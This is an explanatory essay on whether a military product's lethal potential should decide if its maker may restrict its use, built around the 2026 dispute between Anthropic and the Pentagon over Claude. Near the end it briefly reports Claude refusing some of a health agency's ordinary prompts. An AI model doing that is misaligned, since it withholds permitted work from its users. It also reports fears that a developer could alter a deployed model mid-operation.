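# Whether the Lethality of a Military Product Should Decide If Its Developer May Limit Its Use

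## The dispute and the two arguments

Companies that sell to armed forces sometimes set usage limits, which are conditions on how the buyer may use the product. Suppose that one company sells a missile and forbids the buyer to fire it at power stations. Another sells an AI model, a program that can read, write, analyse and plan, and forbids the buyer to let it pick human targets on its own. Both buyers have paid, both products can do the forbidden thing, and the law may well permit it. People disagree about whether a developer (the company that makes the product) should be able to set such limits. One prominent view is that this should depend on the product's lethal potential, which is the amount of death and destruction it can cause, or help to cause, in the uses open to its buyer. On this view, the missile's maker should have next to no say over its targets, and the AI company's say should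 depend on how deadly its model is.

The question became a practical one in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded that the AI company Anthropic give up two limits on the military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department moved to shut the company out of defence work. (The department, the Pentagon for short, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and many documents in the dispute use that name.)

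### Usage policies and "any lawful use"

Claude is a general-purpose model, and customers use it for many tasks that Anthropic did not individually choose. Anthropic therefore has a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do with the model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts, quotes the company as describing the forbidden uses as "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". The version that applied to Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets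 without further human intervention. Both limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems.

A developer's limit on use differs from a statement about what a product can do. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who was working in the Trump administration in July 2025, uses a fighter jet to explain the difference. A manufacturer sets a technical constraint when it certifies the jet only up to a certain altitude, so that flying higher breaches the warranty. It sets a policy limit when it tells the air force that it may not fly above that altitude. Ball thinks the military should probably refuse policy limits, but he observes that two administrations had accepted Anthropic's and that no law forbids them, partly because the line is so hard to draw. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is hard to classify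 because it takes the form of a prohibition but rests on a judgment that today's models are not good enough for the job.

An "any lawful use" clause lets the customer use the product for every purpose the law permits, whatever the developer's own policy says. The clause makes a difference only where the law allows something the developer would forbid, and both of Anthropic's limits cover at least some such uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that a capable model could assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* identifies no statute specifically on autonomous weapons, only the Pentagon's own policy. Emil Michael, the under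 secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, considers the existing rules sufficient. He said, as Breaking Defense reported, that surveillance law had already "been run through the democratic process" and that the department had issued regulations on autonomy for years.

The clause also affects who interprets the law. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under "any lawful use" the government is the first and often the only interpreter when it matters. A contractor who disagrees can pursue a dispute, but it may take months or years to resolve.

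A developer may supply a model to the military under a direct agreement with the Pentagon, or a defence contractor may build the model into its own platform and sell that. Claude was supplied both ways. It reached classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the contractor Palantir, and according to Washington Post reporting that Tillipman cites, it was generating proposed targets there during the 2026 US campaign against Iran. When a contractor sells a model as part of a platform, the terms of the model's use may be set in a commercial agreement between the contractor and the developer. Ball reports that officials worried that the Pentagon could come to rely on another company's product and then find that Anthropic's limits applied to it.

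### From the July 2025 agreement to the designation

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. The two limits were in force at the time, and the Pentagon did not treat them as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance with the same limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

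The dispute began in the autumn over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for giving the department's three million civilian and military staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December Michael put a hypothetical case to Amodei, in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help to stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later declared in the court case that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

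On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In the Department of War's AI strategy memo (2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that phrase as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Hegseth also called for AI to "compound the lethality of our military" and judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making a model do what people intend.

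Michael and Amodei kept exchanging draft contract language. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in person. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI also had Pentagon contracts. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which excludes the supplier from certain defence work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

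Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He added that the Pentagon was free to choose another contractor and that the company would help with the handover.

The following afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others already using it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Anthropic received the formal letter of designation on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei new contract language and written, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Two federal courts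 later reached opposite results on whether the government's exclusion of the company could stay in force.

### Argument A: a deadlier product leaves its maker less control

When Hegseth announced the designation, he accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation rests on an argument that many others have made at greater length, which goes roughly as follows.

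- A1. Decisions about the use of force belong to public authorities that answer to voters, legislatures and courts.
- A2. A developer that limits what armed forces may do with its product takes part of those decisions for itself.
- A3. The greater the lethal potential of the product, the larger the part the developer takes.
- Conclusion A. Lethal potential therefore settles how much control a developer may keep over use: the deadlier the product, the less control.

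The conclusion is a lethality rule, meaning a rule that lets lethal potential decide the matter, and here more lethality means less control.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, has defended the first two premises. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that these decisions must stay "in the hands of the people" and that the alternative is a "corporatocracy". In a post that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* reprints in part, he also explains how a limit that sounds simple can affect operations. Someone has to decide what counts as autonomous or defensive, such as whether it is defence to protect a ship that is taking part in an attack. If the developer decides, it has made a military judgment. Even a writer in Lawfare who supports Anthropic's lawsuit told the company that its red lines "need some refinement".

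Amuse on X's *Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, a partisan newsletter essay, makes the case with the example of a tank manufacturer that wins a $200 million contract and delivers the vehicles. The President orders a lawful deployment, but the manufacturer decides that the campaign violates international law and disables the tanks. The essay accepts that a company may decline to sell weapons, but argues that once it has sold them it cannot demand a share in commanding them. The comparison is unfair because the tank maker objects to a particular campaign and can disable the product, whereas Anthropic named two kinds of use in advance and could not switch off a model that the Pentagon was running.

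Luckey's reasoning does not depend on how deadly the product is. He writes that the presence of AI "does not change the underlying calculus", and if A1 and A2 are enough, they count against limits on a transport plane as much as on a missile. A3, the idea that the maker's claim weakens as the product becomes more destructive, comes mostly from comparisons with nuclear weapons. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, starts from Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson argues that if AI is or becomes that powerful, the United States cannot tolerate a private company that dictates terms to its military. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) makes the milder argument that an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to control anything as powerful as a nuclear weapon. Thompson agrees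 with Luckey about democracy but says his own argument is a different one, about power and who will tolerate whom. Argument A therefore combines a principle about democratic authority with a claim about scale that Thompson, at least, defends on other grounds.

"Control" also has more than one meaning in these comparisons. It can mean that a state controls who builds a dangerous technology, or that the state is free to use the technology as it likes. The podcaster Robert Wiblin relies on this difference to answer the charge that AI safety advocates, who have long asked for government oversight, are hypocrites to complain now. He replies that someone can want public oversight of how companies train powerful models without wanting the government to force a company to permit mass surveillance.

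### Argument B: a limit on software is not control over a weapon

Anthropic accepted A1 outright. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he described the two limits as concerning "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The opposing argument combines this distinction with a claim about what kind of thing software is.

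- B1. A general-purpose model is a capability with many uses, and not a weapon.
- B2. A limit on some of those uses leaves military decisions where they were: the armed forces still decide whether, where and how to fight.
- B3. The reason for denying a weapon's maker any say over its use is to keep military decisions in public hands.
- Conclusion B. The rule for weapons therefore does not carry over to a developer's limits on software.

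B2 contradicts A2, and the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon was mostly about this point. Michael's account of the December meeting is the Pentagon's best evidence, because a commander who must call a company during an attack is not deciding alone. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Michael's own declaration describes the call as a way to get an exception to a limit. Both points rebut the charge that Anthropic wanted a general power of approval, but they are a weaker defense of B2, since a ban with no exceptions would also have left the commander with fewer options.

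B1 also needs care, because although Claude has many harmless uses, a model that proposes targets in a war is at least part of the means of killing, whether or not anyone calls it a weapon. And if B2 is true of software, it seems to be true of missiles as well, since a maker who forbids strikes on power stations still leaves the buyer to decide nearly everything about the war. Anyone who relies on Argument B must either show that the difference between software and weapons matters here or accept that missile makers may set limits too.

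### The position that lethality calls for more limits

Others agree that lethal potential matters but draw the opposite conclusion, that a deadlier product gives its developer more reason to restrict its use. Part of Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons rests on the danger that an unreliable model poses to soldiers and civilians. IHRB's *Anthropic's line in the sand*, a human rights commentary, likewise finds the company's caution particularly significant where machines automate lethal force. Amuse on X replies that this argument "confuses reliability with sovereignty". It accepts that armed forces should test what they field, but argues that the chance a product will fail does not show that its maker should decide how it is used.

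Arguments about lethality fit Anthropic's surveillance limit poorly, because compiling a file on a citizen does not in itself kill anyone. Conclusion A would still rule out the surveillance limit along with the weapons limit, because the rule depends on how lethal the product is and both limits apply to the same model. A rule that called for more limits on deadlier uses would not justify the surveillance limit either, so its justification has to be something other than lethality.

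## What lethal potential is, and which products have it

Anyone applying a lethality rule has to judge how lethal a product is. That is easy enough for a bomb but much harder for a computer program, which harms nobody until people connect it to other equipment or act on its output. There are at least three reasonable measures of lethality, and which products rank as the deadliest depends on the measure used.

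### Three measures

The simplest measure is destructive effect, the death and damage that one use of the product causes by itself. Engineers can estimate it for a warhead from the explosive charge, the fragments and the kind of target. A missile scores high, while a program that finds targets, a satellite link that carries commands to drones and a general-purpose model all score zero. The claim that Claude is not a weapon (premise B1) relies on something like this measure.

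One can also rank products by the worst outcome each makes possible, which changes the order. A missile with a conventional warhead can destroy a building, but a targeting program with a systematic error can send hundreds of missiles to the wrong buildings. A general-purpose model can also choose targets, and people can use it for cyberattacks or to design other weapons, so it ranks highest. Thompson's comparison between AI and nuclear weapons uses this measure. However, a product's rank depends on how many further steps by other people one counts, and it is hard to know where to stop. Steel and electricity also make terrible outcomes possible if one counts enough steps.

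The remaining measure is causal share, the product's contribution to a killing that other components complete. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, calculates this share by averaging what each component adds to the joint result over every order in which the components could join. Suppose that an air force with missiles and a satellite link can strike 10 targets a day when human analysts find them, and 50 with a targeting program. Without missiles or without a link it can strike nothing. The three components can join in six orders. The program adds 40 strikes in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four, so its share is 80/6, or about 13 strikes a day. The missiles and the link get about 18 each, even though the link contains no explosive. If the air force then buys a second, identical link, the first link's share falls to 5, although the link itself has not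 changed.

With a conventional warhead on the missile, the four products compare roughly as follows.

| Product | Destructive effect | Worst outcome | Causal share in a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | High | Lowest of the four | High |
| Targeting program | None | High | Depends on how many targets analysts would find without it |
| Satellite link | None | Middling, and higher if many weapons depend on it | As high as the missile's, unless there is a spare |
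| General-purpose model | None | Highest | Anything from almost none to the targeting program's |

Under Conclusion A, whether a company may limit the use of its product depends on how lethality is measured. If lethality means destructive effect, Anthropic may keep its limits but the missile maker may not. If it means the worst possible outcome, Anthropic has the weakest claim of the four companies to keep its limits. If it means causal share, the answer depends on what the armed forces do with the model and what else they own. The opposite rule, that deadlier products call for more limits, also gives different results depending on the measure.

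### Who selects the target: Directive 3000.09

Governments already classify military products, mostly by criteria other than lethality. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), classifies them mainly by who selects the target. A weapon system that selects and engages targets by itself is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model.

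The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes unguided munitions and mines, although both can kill large numbers of people. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system.

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon exempts some systems, chiefly operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks and target objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver. An approval covers a particular combination of algorithms, missions, environments and targets. If one of these changes substantially, the weapon needs a new review, even if the warhead is the same.

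Contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The directive does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But a human can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a note on the Anthropic dispute.

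Software falls under the directive when it is part of a weapon system. If the operator still makes the decision, software that points out or ranks possible targets can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review. A separate program that only advises a headquarters is probably outside the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step military tasks. It warns that definitions centred on the weapon may fit poorly when the autonomy is elsewhere in the network.

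The directive's text may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. In a letter his office published, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against a rapid revision that shortened testing, reduced safeguards or limited human judgment.

### Whether the weapon is legal: Article 36

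International law applies a different test to new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policies. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous weapons both before development and before fielding.

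A reviewer checks, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. A very deadly weapon can pass these checks. For example, a 2,000-pound bomb is lawful if the attacker aims it properly. But a 1995 treaty bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though they need not kill anyone.

Whether decision-support software needs a review depends on how one reads "means or method of warfare", which the protocol does not define. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only weapons and the equipment that directly delivers force, so a program that recommends targets needs no review, just as a map needs none. On a broader reading, an army that lets a program draw up its target lists has adopted a new method of warfare. Software that plans food deliveries would need no review on either reading. The broader reading seems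 better where officers rely heavily on the program, because a program that mistakes civilians for fighters can then cause the unlawful attacks that a review is supposed to prevent. But each state conducts its own reviews, and the protocol sets up no body to decide which reading is correct.

States are also trying to agree on rules for autonomous weapons. In September 2026 a UN group of government experts characterised such a weapon as a combination of weapons and "technological components that, operating together," can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. A component alone does not meet this definition. *'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that UN talks ended on 21 November with a pledge to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia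 and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. For now, developers and defence ministries have no agreed international rule to cite in place of their own definitions.

### Military or dual-use: the export lists

US export law divides products in a third way. The State Department controls exports of items on the US Munitions List, and governments often set conditions on how foreign buyers use such arms. The Commerce Department controls exports of most other sensitive goods, including dual-use goods. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) defines dual-use technology as technology suitable for both civilian and military purposes, and calls AI the "quintessential" example.

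An exporter decides whether a product belongs on the Munitions List by checking it against the list's descriptions, some of which extend to parts "specially designed" for a listed item. The broader policy is to list items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage, which is quite different from lethality. For example, the Commerce Department has controlled exports of most semi-automatic rifles since 2020, while the strongest grade of body armour is on the Munitions List. Commercial communications satellites were added to the Munitions List in 1999, and most returned to Commerce Department control in 2014, although their lethality had not changed.

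Export controls tend to treat software like the hardware it serves. If a company writes a program to guide a listed missile, the State Department controls the program as well. The Commerce Department ordinarily controls a general-purpose model sold to banks and hospitals. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, the numbers produced by training that make a model work. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training. The rule was closer to the worst-outcome measure than anything on the Munitions List, since officials were using computing power as a stand-in for what a model might enable. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

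For many dual-use goods, the classification alone does not determine whether an export needs a licence. The Commerce Department may let an item go to a civilian customer without a licence but require one if a foreign military will use it, because officials cannot judge the danger well enough from the item alone.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose an army buys a general-purpose AI model and uses it, with the same weights, for three jobs. A logistics office uses it to plan deliveries of fuel, food and ammunition. An intelligence unit uses it to analyze drone footage and intercepted messages and to propose targets, which an officer accepts or rejects. Another unit connects it to an armed drone, and the model picks a target within an assigned area and attacks without human approval.

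Supply planning falls outside Directive 3000.09 and needs no legal review as a weapon. The armed drone is an autonomous weapon, so it needs a legal review and, unless an exemption applies, senior approval at both stages. The treatment of the target proposals depends on whether the model is part of a weapon system. If it is, the system is semi-autonomous, because the officer selects the target. If the model is separate software, the directive probably does not apply, and whether it needs a legal review depends on how "means or method" is read. Under export law, the armed drone and any software written specially for it are on the Munitions List, but the unmodified model is still a commercial product. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would rule out only the drone.

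If the drone carried a camera instead of an explosive, the model might select the same vehicles, but the drone would only photograph them, and the directive would no longer apply because the drone would be unarmed. The supply plan, meanwhile, may contribute more to the day's deaths than the armed drone does if the army's guns would have run out of shells without it. Lethality is therefore a property of the assembled system and how people use it, and the model's contribution can range from trivial to decisive.

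Even a finished weapon leaves some of this undecided. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by Luckey's company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still approve each attack. The same aircraft could be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on its settings and its operators' procedures. Still, a missile maker has done most of the assembly before the sale, and the buyer mainly chooses when to fire and at what, which is probably why a lethality rule sounds sensible for missiles. The seller of a general-purpose model supplies a component, and the buyer does most of the assembly later.

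A rule that officials apply at the moment of sale therefore has to rely on a guess or a convention about how the model will be used. Officials could classify the model by its intended use, but the army may use it for supply planning at first and for targeting a year later, and the developer may not find out. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive had to ask Palantir whether the troops had used Claude in the raid.

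Officials could instead classify the model by the deadliest use open to the buyer. That would be circular, because a usage limit changes which uses are open, so the rule would support whichever result the parties had already reached. If the army accepts a ban on autonomous weapons, the model's lethal potential is lower, and under Conclusion A the developer has a better claim to keep the ban. If the army refuses the ban, the potential is higher and the developer has to drop it.

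A defender of Conclusion A can avoid the circularity by counting every use that the law permits, before any contract narrows the list. This gives a definite answer, but almost any capable model would then count as highly lethal, and its developer would lose the right to limit its use even for logistics. The same might be true of a database or a mapping program. The remaining option is to judge each use separately, so that the developer has less say over use in a drone than over use in supply planning. This is more plausible, but the developer's say would then depend on the use, not on the lethality of the product.

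### Whether the limits are too vague to apply

If the use is what counts, the parties need to be able to tell one use from another, which Pentagon officials doubted they could do. Scientific American cites an Axios report in which a senior official complained of a "considerable gray area" around Anthropic's two limits and called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with the company.

The complaint is strongest for surveillance. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" work on interpreting the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said that any mass data collection someone asks an AI to examine is, in a sense, mass surveillance. His charitable explanation of the official's complaint is that AI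 has made surveillance impossible to define. His other explanation is that officials want to use the models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but would rather not say so. Asaro gave no evidence for the second explanation, and the official's point about negotiating case by case could be right whatever the motive.

Autonomous weapons are easier to define. Scientific American considers the definition narrow enough to manage. The Pentagon also has little basis for calling the term unusable, since its own directive has a definition very close to Anthropic's, and officials must apply that definition to decide which weapons need senior review.

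Some cases are still hard to judge. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a human selected. A UN report described the possible autonomous use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that attacked retreating forces without a data link to its operator. Some analysts called it fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" human judgment is even vaguer, and deliberately so. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level varies with the circumstances.

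A definition can be useful even if some cases are hard to classify, and the tank example is as hard under the Pentagon's rule as under Anthropic's. But the Pentagon is better equipped to settle such cases, because it has a working group to advise on doubtful weapons and senior officials to decide. Someone must also settle doubtful cases under a usage limit in a contract. If that person works for the developer, Luckey's objection that a company is making a military judgment applies. The official's complaint is therefore more persuasive as an objection to who interprets the limit than as an argument that no one can define it.

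A narrow definition also excludes some systems with high lethal potential. Asaro points to Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has reportedly used to generate very long lists of targets for human approval. He accepts that such systems fall outside the strict definition because a person approves the strikes, but he worries that officers come to depend on the software and may not look closely at each target. Such a system could contribute to far more deaths than a drone that picks its own targets, and Anthropic's limit would permit it as long as a human made the final choice.

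## The argument that a deadlier product leaves less room for its maker's limits

Argument A can be made more strongly than most of its supporters make it. A usage limit in a military contract works like a small private law. Unelected people write it, voters cannot vote them out, and it can bind officials who took office after the military signed. A deadlier product seems to make this worse, because the limit affects more serious decisions and the armed forces lose more if the supplier refuses a use at a bad moment. The company may even become powerful enough to rival the state. These worries are about authority, dependence and power, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

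### Authority

When Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off, both objected that the company was claiming authority it didn't have. In posts that the US District Court for the Northern District of California reprints, Trump accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael called Anthropic's position undemocratic. Lawfare reported him as saying that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that no company may dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Amuse on X adds that if a supplier takes over part of a military decision, it becomes harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

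In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver presents a theory of civilian control in which civilian leaders are principals, who give instructions, and the military is their agent. The agent may know much more about war, but it is shirking if it does something other than what the principals want, even when its judgment is better. Feaver says that civilians have a right to be wrong. If an expert general may not overrule a mistaken president, a software company's expertise gives it no better claim. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail. On Feaver's view, that gives officials a good reason to listen to him, but they may still decide otherwise.

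However, the theory fits officers better than contractors. Military law requires an officer to obey lawful orders, while a company only has to do what it has promised. A developer would be shirking, in Feaver's sense, if it promised any lawful use and then delivered a model that quietly refused some tasks. Anthropic stated its limits openly, and civilian officials accepted them. Even if the contract was unwise, the officials' right to be wrong presumably includes the right to sign it.

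Michael's answer is that the Biden officials who made the first Anthropic deals had been "asleep at the wheel" (Pirate Wires, 2026). He had found 25 pages of restrictions on what he could do with the model, including one on planning missile or bomb strikes. A new administration should be able to get out of terms like these. But the Trump administration made its own agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, Anthropic later gave up most of the restrictions, and the district court described the Pentagon as free to choose another AI vendor. Elected officials therefore kept their authority over the contract as long as leaving it was a real option.

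The tank example has a similar problem, because Amuse on X concedes that the tank maker may decline to sell. If a company may refuse to sell at all, it seems it may also sell for every purpose except two, which leaves the buyer with more than a refusal would.

A defender of Argument A can reply that a right to refuse does not always include a right to attach conditions. A citizen may donate to a mayor's campaign or keep the money, but may not donate on condition that the mayor approves a building permit. That condition is corrupt because it exchanges money for a public decision, and a usage limit might likewise exchange a product for a decision about military policy. However, the donor's condition covers something other than the gift, whereas Anthropic's terms covered only its own model, so the Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons with other software. The comparison would be much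 closer if Anthropic had offered Claude on condition that the Pentagon give up autonomous weapons altogether.

Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, makes a related reply to Luckey, arguing that democracy requires elected leaders to decide about national security but does not require anyone to supply them for every purpose on terms that the government alone sets. That seems right, and it is the main weakness of the argument from authority. Wiblin is less convincing when he suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome a limit that would restrain a less scrupulous successor, because Luckey's worry is exactly that private contracts would restrict future officials. Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' limits on military use as to say that the military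 should use the tools however it wants. This makes it harder to claim that Anthropic was thwarting the public, although a poll does not give a company any authority.

According to Semafor, the military believes the Pentagon should decide how to use a model, as it does with any other technology or weapon it buys. The forecaster Peter Wildeford makes a similar point in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, noting that Raytheon does not choose targets for its missiles and Lockheed Martin does not choose missions for its aircraft. Wildeford opposed the threats against Anthropic but calls the Pentagon's principle "entirely defensible".

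But Anthropic also left targets and missions to the Pentagon. A closer parallel would be a bomber that Lockheed Martin sold on condition that it never carry nuclear weapons. The air force might well refuse those terms. If it accepted, Lockheed Martin would have limited the bomber's uses, but officers would still choose every mission within those limits.

Wildeford's better argument is that if every contractor could exclude a few uses on moral grounds, the armed forces would face a patchwork of private restrictions, and corporate boards would together shape military doctrine even if no single board had much influence. A modern aircraft contains parts from hundreds of suppliers, so one exclusion from each could leave the air force free to do very little with it. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse usage limits as a general policy. But it applies to the makers of radios and engines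 as much as to the makers of bombs, so it does not support the idea that deadlier products leave less room for limits.

### Dependence

A commander who builds an operation around a product needs to know that it will stay available. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which Michael described how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose access. In his memo of 2 March, which the Pentagon used to justify the designation, he warned that the company might disable or alter its model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The district court later found that Anthropic had no means of doing this to a delivered model, but the Pentagon had older reasons to worry about suppliers. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which used machine learning to sort drone footage. Google pulled out after thousands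 of its employees signed a petition in 2018, and Wildeford writes that analysts lost tools they had been promised and some programs had to start again.

Michael's examples are emergencies. In one he described to Pirate Wires, hundreds of drones descend on a base at night while people sleep, and only an AI-guided laser can react in time. He said Anthropic granted an exception for that. The other is the hypersonic missile attack he put to Amodei in December, with 90 seconds left to respond. An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti that the claim that Amodei had wanted officials to call for permission first was "patently false", and that every version of the company's proposed contract language allowed missile defence. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

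Whoever is right about the meeting, Michael also complains more generally that he cannot foresee every exception a department of three million people will need. A Pentagon official made the same point to Albergotti, saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." This objection is strong against exceptions that a company grants case by case, but weaker against limits that both sides have fixed in writing. If a developer forbids autonomous weapons except for defence against missiles and drones, an army can plan around that limit by buying a different system for the forbidden jobs. If a developer instead forbids whatever it finds unacceptable when the time comes, the army cannot plan around the limit because it does not know what the limit is.

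No written list can cover every emergency, and public rules have an advantage over private ones when something unforeseen happens. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review when the need is urgent. If the limit is in a contract, only the company can waive it, so the commander has to call the company. The parties could avoid this by letting a named official suspend the limit in an emergency and report it afterwards, but a company that distrusted the Pentagon would probably not agree.

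The Pentagon can also reduce its dependence without removing the limits. It can keep a second supplier or require long notice before a supplier leaves. Wiblin says Anthropic's contract already prevented the company from suddenly cutting the military off, and that the government later accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI. In its February statement, Anthropic promised to keep its models available, on its proposed terms, for as long as a handover required. A public promise may offer little assurance in a war, but a contract could make it binding.

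Google's withdrawal from Maven poses a problem for the argument from dependence. The harm came from a company ending its work for the military, which almost everyone in this debate, including Amuse on X, agrees a company may do. An "any lawful use" clause would not have prevented it, since a developer that accepts the clause can still decline to renew. A supplier that stays with two stated limits is arguably more dependable than one that accepts any lawful use and leaves after the first scandal. Wildeford also warns that companies that see the Pentagon punish Anthropic may decide never to work on classified networks, which would leave the military with fewer alternatives.

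Michael has a further reason to want another supplier, however. The Pentagon is trying to give more autonomy to swarms of drones and underwater vehicles, and he told reporters, according to The Republic, that he needed "a reliable, steady partner" who would work with him on it. A developer that forbids autonomous weapons is a poor choice for that job, however dependable it is in others. (Anthropic did offer to work with the Pentagon on research to make such weapons more reliable.)

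Dependence has little to do with how deadly a product is. It comes from how quickly the user needs the product and whether anything else can do its job, so a bomb with three interchangeable makers creates less dependence than a satellite link with one. Michael's two best examples are a laser that burns drones and a system that shoots down missiles. Neither needs to kill anyone, but people would die if it were unavailable. Even an agency that fights no wars can have the problem. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and the agency had to wait while Anthropic and its partners arranged a suitable version.

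### Power

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that international law depends on power because nobody stands above states to enforce it. Some weapons change what even a powerful state can do. The United States can bomb Iran, he writes, but attacking North Korea is far more complicated because it has nuclear weapons. If AI belongs in the same class, as Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons implies, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military. Thompson concludes that either Anthropic accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

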